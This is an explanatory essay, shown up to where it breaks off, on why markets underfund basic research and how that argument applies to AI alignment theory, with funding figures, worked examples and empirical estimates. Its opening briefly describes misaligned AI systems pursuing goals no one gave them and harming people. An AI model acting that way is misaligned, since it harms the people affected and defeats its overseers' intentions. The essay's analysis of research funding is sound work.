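# The economics of underinvestment in basic research, applied to AI alignment theory

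## What is alignment theory, and who pays for it?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that act as their makers and users intend. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor (now called Coefficient Giving), says that misaligned systems might pursue goals no one gave them and harm people in the process. The British government's AI Security Institute divides the work into two questions in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that never attempt them.

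Alignment theory is the search for general, principled reasons why an AI system will or will not act as intended, reasons that would still hold for next year's model. Much other alignment research consists of examining a particular model, finding a fault and training it away. The three main branches of alignment theory are agent foundations, formal verification and interpretability theory. Economists have argued since 1959 that markets underfund basic science because its returns are uncertain, distant and hard for the funder to keep. How well that argument fits alignment theory depends on what the theory consists of and who already pays for it.

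### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason, decide, and keep or change their goals. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published one of its best-known results, logical induction, in 2016.

The result concerns a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability theory works well for uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain, but it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, the definition of π settles whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7, so the standard theory allows only the probabilities 0 and 1, even though a sensible person who cannot do the calculation would say one in ten.

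Garrabrant and colleagues made sense of that answer by picturing a market. Each mathematical claim trades as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which serves as its probability for the claim. A separate process slowly lists proved theorems. The traders are computer programs whose strategies must run in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

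Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for each of a long series of far-off digits. A trader who bought every share would lose 5 cents about nine times in ten and gain 95 cents about one time in ten, and would grow rich. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep that price forever. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the inductor's prices settle at 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one.

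The algorithm is relevant to alignment because anyone who wants to predict what a complicated program will do faces the same kind of uncertainty. The code determines the answer, but working it out may take too much computation. The algorithm is very far from being a product and runs far too slowly for any real computer. Its value so far lies in showing what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty would look like. MIRI shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's events and grants posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

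### Formal verification

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. The specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers, for example, requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

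Testing cannot establish that the program meets the specification, because there are about 10^192 possible lists of ten 64-bit numbers alone. A proof covers every list of every length. For a program that sorts by inserting one number at a time, the proof uses induction. An empty list is already in order, and inserting a number in the right place in an ordered list keeps it in order without losing any numbers. A proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, then checks the proof line by line.

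This branch is already in commercial use for ordinary software, where engineers use verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 when failure would be expensive. Commercial use for AI systems is much further off. Nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its user" as a formula. The behaviour of a large neural network also depends on billions of numbers that training produced, so a prover has no programmer's reasoning to follow.

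### Interpretability theory

Interpretability theory is about how trained neural networks represent and compute things, and how they learn to do so. One of its ideas is superposition, which means that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed how this works using networks small enough to draw on paper.

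One of these networks was trained to compress five inputs into two internal numbers and then recover all five. When the inputs were usually active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each input was rarely active, it kept all five, representing them as arrows in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows stand 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle); the other pairs stand 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If one input is on at strength 1, the network's readings for the five inputs are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero, as such networks do, leaves only the correct input. If two inputs that are not neighbours are on, the same steps reduce both to zero, and the only positive reading belongs to the input between them, which is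 off. The trick is therefore useful only when inputs seldom coincide. Many real concepts meet this condition; few sentences, for example, mention both Portuguese grammar and bicycle repair.

Superposition may explain why a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which is a reason not to interpret a network one neuron at a time. It is somewhere between the other two in how close it is to a product. Investors have put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, but such a company can sell tools and services, to which the theory contributes only indirectly. The pull towards near-term use also affects research at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had long worked mainly on a full account of how networks function, but had shifted over the past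 year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's priorities still include basic science of how models think and generalise, alongside monitoring models and investigating unwanted behaviour.

### Some economic vocabulary

Basic research is done to gain understanding, without a specific product in mind, while applied research is done for a known use. A chemist who studies why dough stretches is doing basic research, and a miller who looks for a flour that makes dough rise faster is doing applied research.

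Economists call a good public if it is both non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it, while a sandwich is rival because once someone has eaten it, nobody else can. A good is non-excludable if people can't be kept from using it. A town can't stop passers-by from watching its fireworks, so the display is non-excludable, unlike a film at a cinema that can turn away people without tickets.

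Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give global examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods. Ocean fish stocks are open to all but rival, since a fish caught by one boat can't be caught by another. Academic journals are what economists call club goods, which are non-rival but excludable, because a publisher can charge for access.

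A journal publisher can restrict access to an article, but any reader can still repeat the theorem in it to a colleague. A company can keep a theorem to itself by never publishing it. Mathematical knowledge is therefore always non-rival, but it becomes non-excludable only when somebody makes it public. The safety it provides is non-excludable even if the theorem stays secret. If a company uses a secret theorem to prevent a disaster, people everywhere are protected, including those who paid nothing.

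That last benefit is a spillover, meaning a benefit or harm that an activity, such as research, brings to people who did not pay for it. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbour's apple trees, and the neighbour pays nothing. A locksmith who publishes a flaw in a common lock causes both kinds of spillover, because the information helps burglars as well as other locksmiths.

### Basic research with a problem in mind

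Scientists who work "without a specific product in view" may still care about practical use. Richard Nelson, the economist whose 1959 paper began the argument about underfunding, came to think that he had partly missed this. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that his study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. To explain the device, Shockley went back to the basic physics of semiconductors, and the resulting theory won him a Nobel Prize.

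The political scientist Donald Stokes put this kind of work in what he called "Pasteur's quadrant". He sorted research by whether it is meant to produce fundamental understanding and whether it is meant to be useful. Niels Bohr studied the atom only to understand it, Thomas Edison sought only useful inventions, and Louis Pasteur studied microbes both to understand them and to stop disease and spoilage. Nelson puts computer science in Pasteur's quadrant, along with oncology and materials science, and holds that most modern scientific research, including most university research, belongs to fields defined by practical application.

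Most alignment theory belongs there as well. Garrabrant and colleagues worked on logical uncertainty at an institute whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe, and Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks to understand large ones. One exception is singular learning theory, which describes how models learn when many settings of their parameters produce the same behaviour. Sumio Watanabe developed it as a branch of mathematical statistics, and alignment researchers took it up only years later.

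A funder of work in Pasteur's quadrant may have an excellent practical reason to want a piece of theory and still be unable to keep the returns. An AI company may badly need to know why its models misbehave, but its rivals need to know the same thing and can use the findings once they are published.

### Who pays

Philanthropy is the easiest source of money to count. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform keeps up to date, listed these sums on 1 November 2026:

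| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

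The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain. Some money appears in two rows, for example when one funder gives through another. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its causes, which include animal welfare, and Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity, but by November it had not published a list of the grants.

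The growth is still real, and one donor accounts for a little under half of it, more than any other. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the organisation's own totals for technical AI safety, security, and training and support for people in the field: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion on the way for 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 includes the whole of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.) The money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year, so a change of mind in this one household would affect the whole field.

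Governments began funding this work later. *A genealogy of AI safety* records about $340 million from public bodies, led by the UK AI Security Institute with $159 million and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency with $74 million, and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion does not describe 2026, because the dataset holds only 79 itemised grants, counts some multi-year government budgets as already spent, and lacks Coefficient Giving's totals for 2025 and 2026. Some funds also mix public and private money. The UK institute runs one of these, The Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, companies and foundations.

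Most of the money universities spend on this work comes from outside funders, though universities also pay professors, who can choose how to use some of their time. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in Manifund's bulletin, also funds mainly academics.

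The frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, probably employ a large share of the world's alignment researchers, and they disclose the least about what they spend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that laboratories report how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). R&D World puts Anthropic's spending on research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than that of the drug company Eli Lilly. Safety spending can't be calculated by taking 6% of that figure, because the 6% is a share of computing power, and salaries are a separate cost. Anthropic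 also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) noted. This is especially true of theory, much of which needs very little compute.

Headcounts would be a better guide, but outsiders have to guess at them. In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment in safety roles close to a rounding error compared with the money spent on making models more powerful.

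None of these sources isolates theory. Funders sort their grants by problem or by type of recipient, and a single grant often pays for both proofs and experiments. *A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest because it tracks agent foundations separately. It finds that this direction faded after 2021, as donors lost interest in theory that had little to do with the large language models then taking over the field. But it groups singular learning theory with tool-building under interpretability, and its figure of $1 million for interpretability grants excludes companies' in-house spending. It also reports that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, though the earlier figure is based on only nine events.

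A few recent grants do appear to support theory. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Together these grants equal about a sixth of what the donor expects to commit in 2026, though surely not all of the money is for theory. The evidence of other funding for theory is weaker. The Astera Institute mainly backs Simplex, a small interpretability group. The OpenAI Foundation advertised in September for a director of a programme in formal methods, which include formal verification, and then took the advertisement down. ILIAD funds foundational alignment research inside and outside universities but does not publish the size of its grants.

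## Why would a market underfund basic research?

Companies sometimes pay for science because they want an invention that depends on it. Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why they would pay for less of it than society needs. Kenneth Arrow, who was in frequent contact with Nelson's group at RAND, generalized the argument in 1962.

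### Nelson's argument

Suppose a company is sure that customers would pay well for a plastic that does not melt in an oven. Whether it should try to invent one depends on how much chemists already know, because the expected cost of an invention may exceed the expected revenue until somebody adds to scientific knowledge. Albuquerque (2008) highlights this point in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint of Nelson's paper.

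Knowledge lowers the cost of invention by replacing guesswork. Nelson's 1959 survey, *The Economics of Invention*, notes that Charles Goodyear had little theory to guide him in improving rubber, so he tried one thing after another. The chemists who developed the contact process for making sulphuric acid could work out on paper what most experiments would show, so they ran far fewer.

If the missing knowledge is cheap and easy to specify, the company can commission applied research. Basic research is harder to direct toward a particular answer. Nelson wrote that surprises happen now and then in engineering development but seem to be the rule in basic research. For example, the company might pay for a study of long molecules and learn why dyes stick to wool instead of what it needed to know.

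A plastics company has no dye works in which to use that discovery, however valuable it is. Nelson held that successful basic research very often has practical value in many fields, and most companies work in only a few. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) gives the example of the laser, which engineers went on to use in printers, fibre-optic cables, bar-code scanners, eye surgery and DVD players, and one company is unlikely to be in all of those businesses.

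The laser also shows how long the returns can take. Surgeons first used it to correct vision in 1987, more than twenty years after its development. A company that had paid for the original physics would have waited that long for income from the surgery, when it could have invested the same money in a new factory.

The plastics company might try to sell its discovery to dye makers. Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a law of nature, so once the company published, the dye makers would owe it nothing. If it kept the finding secret, it would still earn nothing from dyes, and the dye makers couldn't use the discovery. Nelson concluded that government should pay most of the cost of basic research. He wanted universities to do the publicly funded work, because academics have reasons to publish what they find.

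A company in many lines of business should therefore do more basic research than a specialised one, because it is more likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery. Nelson described such a company as having "a broad technological base". His example was the chemical company Du Pont, where Wallace Carothers studied long-chain molecules without a particular product in mind. Du Pont believed that almost any breakthrough in this new field would be valuable to it, and the work led to nylon.

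Akcigit and colleagues found that, as Nelson predicted, French firms with a wider range of activities spent a larger share of their research money on basic research between 2000 and 2006. Earlier tests had given mixed results, and Ceccagnoli, Lee and Walsh (2023) suggest a reason in *Reaching beyond low-hanging fruit*, which uses a survey of more than 5,100 American manufacturers. Among products that firms had invented themselves, basic research was associated with greater novelty only if the firm operated in several industries. When the core invention came from outside the firm, the association held whether or not the firm was diversified, perhaps because basic research helps a firm judge other people's inventions. The survey shows only associations, but it suggests that Nelson's prediction applies best where firms have to use their discoveries themselves.

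### Arrow's three failures

By 1962, economists had proved that, under certain conditions, perfect competition leads to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow argued that research violates these conditions in three ways. Its results are uncertain. Whoever pays for the results can't fully control who uses them (inappropriability). And the results cost the same to produce however many people use them (indivisibility).

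Uncertainty would do little harm if people could trade enough kinds of contract. Suppose a farmer whose wheat harvest depends on the rain could sell one contract to deliver wheat only in a wet year and another to deliver it only in a dry year. The income from both would be certain before sowing, so the farmer could choose the most valuable crop without worrying about the weather. With contracts like these for every possible event, no good project would lack money merely because it might fail.

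Real economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Insurance can shift only some risk, because it changes how people behave. A company with fire insurance has less reason to prevent fires, and the insurer can't always tell carelessness from bad luck.

Arrow expected this problem to be especially serious in research. Suppose a laboratory will earn 60 if a project succeeds. An extra month of careful checking would cost 2 and raise the chance of success by five percentage points. The checking is worth 3 to the laboratory (5% of 60), so the laboratory does it. Now suppose an insurer promises to pay 30 if the project fails. Success is then only 30 better than failure, so the checking is worth 1.5, which is less than it costs, and the laboratory skips it.

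A large corporation can insure itself by running many projects. If each project independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, a company with ten projects has a 35% chance that all will fail, while a company with fifty has about a 0.5% chance. Arrow thought this helped, but imperfectly. Investors can also spread their risk by holding shares in many companies, but then the managers who make the decisions no longer receive the full reward for good ones.

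Inappropriability would remain a problem even with good patent laws. Arrow imagined someone discovering, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits, as do a second inventor who is prompted to test related metals and anyone who uses what that inventor finds. A law that made all of them pay their fair share would be unworkably complicated. Information also leaks when a company uses it in a product or an employee takes a job elsewhere.

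Selling information is hard too, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Suppose a chemist offers a battery company a secret way to double the life of its batteries. If the chemist explains the method, the company has it for nothing. If the chemist refuses, the company may offer only what such tips have been worth on average. Even a failed sale gives away some information, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a report on government support for computing. In this case, the company has learned that a reputable chemist thinks the problem can be solved.

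Indivisibility creates a conflict over price. Because findings are non-rival, their ideal price is close to zero, but then nobody earns anything from research. Arrow showed that the conflict remains even if an inventor can collect royalties from every user. For example, suppose competing firms make a product at a cost of 60 per unit, and customers buy 100 units minus the price. At a price of 60, they buy 40 units.

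- An invention that cuts the cost to 50 lets the inventor charge a royalty of 10. The price stays at 60, the inventor collects 400, and customers are no better off.
- An invention that cuts the cost to 10 is worth much more. The inventor's best royalty is 45, which brings the price down to 55, raises sales to 45 and earns 2,025. Customers gain about 213, which the inventor can't collect.

The inventor therefore captures the whole gain from the small improvement but only part of the gain from the large one. Arrow tentatively inferred that markets are biased against major inventions. The royalty also prevents some worthwhile sales, so the total gain from the large invention is about 2,240 instead of the 3,250 it would be if everyone could use it free. A monopolist that already made the product would have less reason to invent than an outsider, because the new profits would replace its old ones.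 In this example it already earns 400, so the large invention would bring it only 1,625 more.

Arrow argued that markets underfund basic research the most because only other researchers use it directly. They are harder to charge than manufacturers, and it is harder to predict what a finding will be worth to them. A company can profit by keeping a finding from its rivals, but that makes everyone else's research less efficient.

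Secrecy is especially harmful early on, when nobody knows which approach is best. Arrow recommended starting with many different studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. Economists would now analyse this strategy in terms of real options. Each decision about what to drop should draw on everyone's findings, which competing companies have reason to withhold.

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that need not make a profit, should pay for research. He was less sure how such a body should decide how much to spend. The best it could do was probably to estimate the returns on past research and spend more if they exceeded the returns on other investments.

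### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a project costs 10 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Success would be worth 400 to society, and the company that paid for the project would keep 15% of that, or 60. In the last row of the table, the payoff comes after twenty years, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year while society discounts it at 3%.

| | Society | Company |
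|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Value if the project succeeds | 400 | 60 |
| Expected value if the payoff is immediate | 40 | 6 |
| Expected value today if the payoff is 20 years away | about 22 | about 0.9 |

Discounting converts future money into its value today. At 10% a year, 1 grows to about 6.7 in twenty years, so the company's expected 6 at that point is worth about 0.9 now. At 3%, 1 grows to about 1.8, so society's expected 40 is worth about 22 now. With or without the delay, the project is a good one for society and a bad one for the company.

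The company keeps 15% because its ownership of the result is weak and it doesn't work in many of the fields that would use it. A company with a broader technological base might keep 30%. Its expected return would be 12, and it would go ahead with the research if the payoff were immediate.

The one-in-ten chance represents uncertainty, which reduces the research's value to society and to the company in the same proportion. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make the company value the research less than society does. But a company that can't afford a long run of failures demands a higher return, which is one reason for it to use a higher discount rate than society does.

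Even a company that could keep the whole 400 would turn the project down because of the delay and the difference in discount rates. An expected 40 in twenty years is worth only about 5.9 to it today. Stronger patents would therefore not persuade the company to fund the project, even if they lasted long enough.

Indivisibility enters the example through the figure of 400, which assumes that everyone who could use the result does so. Suppose a strict patent let the company keep half of the value but drove away so many users that the total fell to 240. If the payoff were immediate, the company could expect 12 and would go ahead. Society could expect 24, which is more than it would get without the project but less than the 40 it could expect if use were free.

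### Too little, and sometimes too much

Nelson and Arrow argued that companies would do too little basic research, not that they would do none. As the National Research Council puts it, the question is whether there will be enough, and showing that companies do some doesn't answer it. Companies may also do research to understand other people's research, a motive that Nathan Rosenberg, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal later studied.

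Markets can also produce too much research of some kinds. A company may redesign a product just to take customers from a rival, even though the new version is hardly better. Several companies may pursue the same invention, each ignoring how its entry lowers the others' chances. A company may spend heavily to finish a few months before a competitor, even though customers gain little from having the product sooner. The National Research Council judged that these effects probably do not outweigh the general tendency to underinvest, but they are a reason to look at where the money goes as well as how much is spent. An industry can spend too much on racing to release products and too little on basic research at the same time.

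Some critics reject the case for public funding. Terence Kealey's *The Case against Public Science* (Cato Unbound, 2013) called the idea that science is fundamentally a public good the "current dogma". Kealey had earlier pointed to sciences that grew out of technology, such as metallurgy, which arose because steel had become important. Nelson replied in *A Science Funding Contrarian* (Issues in Science and Technology) that university research in such fields still helps industry advance, and that this is often its purpose. His reply is convincing because the underfunding argument depends on who can collect the returns from a piece of science, not on whether the science came before the technology.

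### What Nelson later corrected

Nelson reread the two papers in 2006 and still agreed with most of what he had written, but he thought he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly. A calculation like the one above needs a probability of success. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as with dice, from uncertainty, where they do not. In research, Nelson noted, people often have not even imagined the path events will take.

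The National Research Council gives the example of bacteria from Yellowstone's hot springs. They produce an enzyme that survives high temperatures, which made them crucial to developing PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Nobody deciding whether to fund the first study of those bacteria could have estimated the chance of this, because PCR did not exist yet. Nelson and Sidney Winter later developed an evolutionary theory of economic change, in which people with different hunches try competing approaches and find out only afterwards which ones work. A funder who takes this view has less use for a precise estimate of expected value and more reason to back several different approaches.

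Nelson also came to think that economists had misunderstood universities by treating them as a remedy for market failure. An explanation of how universities do basic research well has to cover not only why companies do it badly, but also how scientific communities work and what universities have traditionally been for. For instance, agricultural experiment stations linked to American universities developed techniques for breeding hybrid maize, made them public, and supplied companies with pure lines of seed on generous terms. Arrow had noticed that teaching and research go well together, but described this as "something of a lucky accident" for the economy.

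Basic findings also turned out to be easier to patent than Nelson had assumed. Myriad Genetics, for example, held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer and used them to restrict other people's research in the United States. (The US Supreme Court ruled out patents on naturally occurring DNA in 2013.) In another case, a company developed a working way to isolate stem cells before the firm that held the licence to a broad patent in the area. The company that developed the method first lost the resulting lawsuit and in effect closed down. Nelson did not think such patents solved underfunding. They may encourage companies to do basic research, but they also let the owner shut others out of a whole line of work.

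### Questions for alignment theory

The argument has several premises, and alignment theory may fit some of them better than others.

- Can anyone predict the results? In formal verification, the specification, where anyone can write one, fixes in advance what a successful proof will establish. In agent foundations, researchers are often still looking for the right definitions, which is closer to Knight's kind of uncertainty.
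- Does the sponsor work in the fields where the results are useful? A frontier AI company sells general-purpose models to many industries, which looks like a broad technological base. But if the main benefit is a disaster averted, most of it goes to people who are not that company's customers.
- How long is the wait? The branches differ in how close they are to a product, but in any of them a theorem that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be worth very little, and a steady yearly discount rate does not capture a deadline of that kind.
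- Can the sponsor keep the returns? A secret theorem may leave with a researcher who changes jobs. Selling interpretability tools may be an easier way to profit from theory.
- Can a buyer judge the work before paying? Formal verification may partly escape Arrow's paradox, since a proof checker that both sides trust could confirm that a system meets its specification without the buyer seeing the proof. In agent foundations, a new definition may be the most valuable part, and showing it to a buyer gives it away.
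- What happens if some developers go without? A manufacturer that can't afford a patented process makes a costlier product. An AI company that lacks a piece of alignment theory might release a more dangerous system, and the harm could reach everyone, including the owner of the theory.
- Can the sponsor afford to fail? Theory is cheap enough that a company with a research budget of billions of dollars a year could pay for dozens of failed projects. A small nonprofit with one line of work could not. If large AI companies fund too little theory, the risk of failure is probably not the main reason.

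## How large is the shortfall in ordinary science?

Nelson and Arrow explained why companies would do too little research, but they did not estimate the size of the shortfall. Later economists have tried to, often by comparing the private and social returns to research. The private return is what a company gains from an extra dollar of its own research, and the social return is what everybody gains, including the company. When the social return is much higher, companies are leaving worthwhile projects undone. The estimates come from fields such as medicine, energy and manufacturing, and alignment theory may differ.

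### What companies keep

A company's research helps other companies by giving them ideas and hurts them by taking their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by comparing American companies by both the technologies they patent and the products they sell. For example, a maker of hearing aids and a maker of phone microphones might hold similar patents but share no customers.

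Bloom and colleagues scored the closeness of each pair of companies from 0 to 1. Suppose the hearing-aid maker has half its patents in acoustics and half in batteries, while the microphone maker has all its patents in acoustics. Multiplying the two companies' shares in each patent class and adding the results gives 0.5. Dividing that by the lengths of the two share vectors (0.71 and 1) gives a closeness of 0.71. For each company, they then added up other companies' research, weighted by closeness, and looked at how the company fared as that total grew.

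This method could give a wrong answer if a promising new technology led neighbouring companies both to spend more on research and to prosper. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which affect research spending for reasons unrelated to new opportunities. They concluded that the social return was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies instead of 705 and with data up to 2015. They put the social return at 57.7% and the private return at 13.6%, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the original study. The calculation is short:

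- The median company has sales of about $2.35 a year for every dollar of accumulated research. A 1% rise in its own research raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% rise in its neighbours' research raises it by 0.231%. The social return is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 57.7%.
- The private return leaves out the benefit to neighbours and adds the business that the company takes from rivals, which counts for 0.043. It is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6%.

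About 54 of the 57.7 percentage points therefore go to other companies, and about 10 of the 13.6 points that the company keeps come at its rivals' expense. The exact split depends on strong assumptions, including that all companies have the same sales, research and links to one another. The gap itself is more reliable, because the effect of neighbours' research on productivity held up when Lucking and colleagues used the tax breaks to estimate it, although the effect on companies' market value fell by two-thirds.

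These figures cover all corporate research and development, very little of which is basic. Since the Second World War, American companies have spent about seven times as much on developing products as on basic research, according to *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023).

### Too little basic research, too much applied

Akcigit and colleagues also estimated the shortfall in basic research, using the same data on French firms that supported Nelson's prediction about diversified companies. Their model economy has ten industries, and the average company works in about two of them. As in Nelson's argument, a company can use a basic discovery only in the industries where it already works. For about eight and a half years, whoever builds on the discovery with an applied invention improves a product by 7.9% on average, compared with 5.0% for other applied inventions.

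Akcigit and colleagues set the model's parameters so that simulated companies resembled real ones on 30 measures. One measure was how much more basic research companies do when they work in more industries, which indicates how much they expect to gain from unexpected uses. Another was how often later patents cite a patent, which indicates the size of the invention.

A July 2019 manuscript estimates that companies fail to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings across industries. The table shows the percentage of all workers in each kind of research under different policies. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement in living standards each policy achieves.

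| | Basic research, including public laboratories | Applied research, including new firms | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing 10% subsidy for all company research | 1.1% | 13.3% | none |
| Best uniform subsidy (30%) | 2.0% | 16.0% | 13% |
| Best separate subsidies (49% basic, 11% applied) | 5.6% | 10.8% | 61% |
| Ideal allocation | 6.7% | 10.2% | 100% |

The share of workers who do research, 14%, is close to the ideal of 17%. But only about 7% of researchers do basic research, when the ideal is 40%. Some of the excess applied research mainly takes customers from rivals.

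A uniform subsidy makes both kinds of research cheaper. It moves some workers into basic research but about three times as many into applied research, which already had too many. Separate rates for basic and applied research avoid most of this waste. When Akcigit and colleagues removed basic research from the model, the best policy was a tax of about 4% on research.

If basic and applied research had separate subsidy rates, companies might label applied work as basic. Akcigit and colleagues found that the gains from separate rates would remain if companies mislabelled less than about half of their applied research, because the government could lower the applied rate to compensate. They also cite evidence that relabelled administrative costs made up about 30% of the extra research spending that Chinese companies reported after a tax cut.

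The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The ideal allocation would raise living standards by the equivalent of 4.6% more consumption in the main model, but by only 2.0% in a version where some companies can never do basic research. The best subsidy rates in that version are 42% for basic research and 4% for applied research. The best rates also fall if companies keep much of their basic research secret, because others then have less to build on.

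### The same mistake in AI safety

Suppose a government gave AI companies a 30% tax credit for all safety research. A company already has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers or leaking their data. If it spends $90 million a year on such work and $10 million on alignment theory, it receives $30 million without changing anything, and $27 million of that is for the commercially useful work. The credit might even reduce theory research if the company expands its commercial work by reassigning people who could have done theory.

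A credit for theory alone would cost $3 million at the same rate, leaving $27 million to pay for theory that the company would not otherwise do. The government would need to check what companies called theory, and it could require them to publish the results unless publication was dangerous.

The comparison with the French firms is imperfect. In the economic model, applied research is overfunded largely because companies use it to take one another's customers. Some applied safety work, such as testing whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon, mainly protects people who are not customers, so companies may do too little of it too. The case for a subsidy depends on whether the company would have done the work anyway, and theory is only one kind of work it might not do.

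### What public money has returned

Governments may fail to obtain the large social returns to research if officials choose poor projects. Economists have tested this by studying public research money that was distributed more or less by luck.

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies, and some states add their own money. Whether a company gets the extra money depends on its location, which has little to do with the quality of its idea. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) uses these additions to isolate the effect of the money. It finds that for every patent grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, many of them in technologies quite different from those the grants were meant to support.

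They found those other patents by comparing the wording of the department's calls for proposals with descriptions of patent classes. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), counting only patents that cited the funded work would have missed about half of the spillovers. Only 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States. A government can recover some of the domestic benefit through taxes but not the benefit that goes abroad, so even a large country has some reason to underfund research.

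Medical research shows a similar pattern. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) estimate that an extra $10 million of funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, leads to a net 2.3 additional private-sector patents. Their estimate relies on NIH review rules that give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They note that such patents are hard to value. Patents would be an even worse measure of alignment theory, because a useful theorem may lead to none.

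Fieldhouse and Mertens measured productivity across the American economy instead of using patents. They studied 218 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since World War II, according to Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. They searched historical records for the reason behind each change and set aside those that were responses to the state of the economy. They kept changes such as the expansion of space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had little to do with how the economy was doing.

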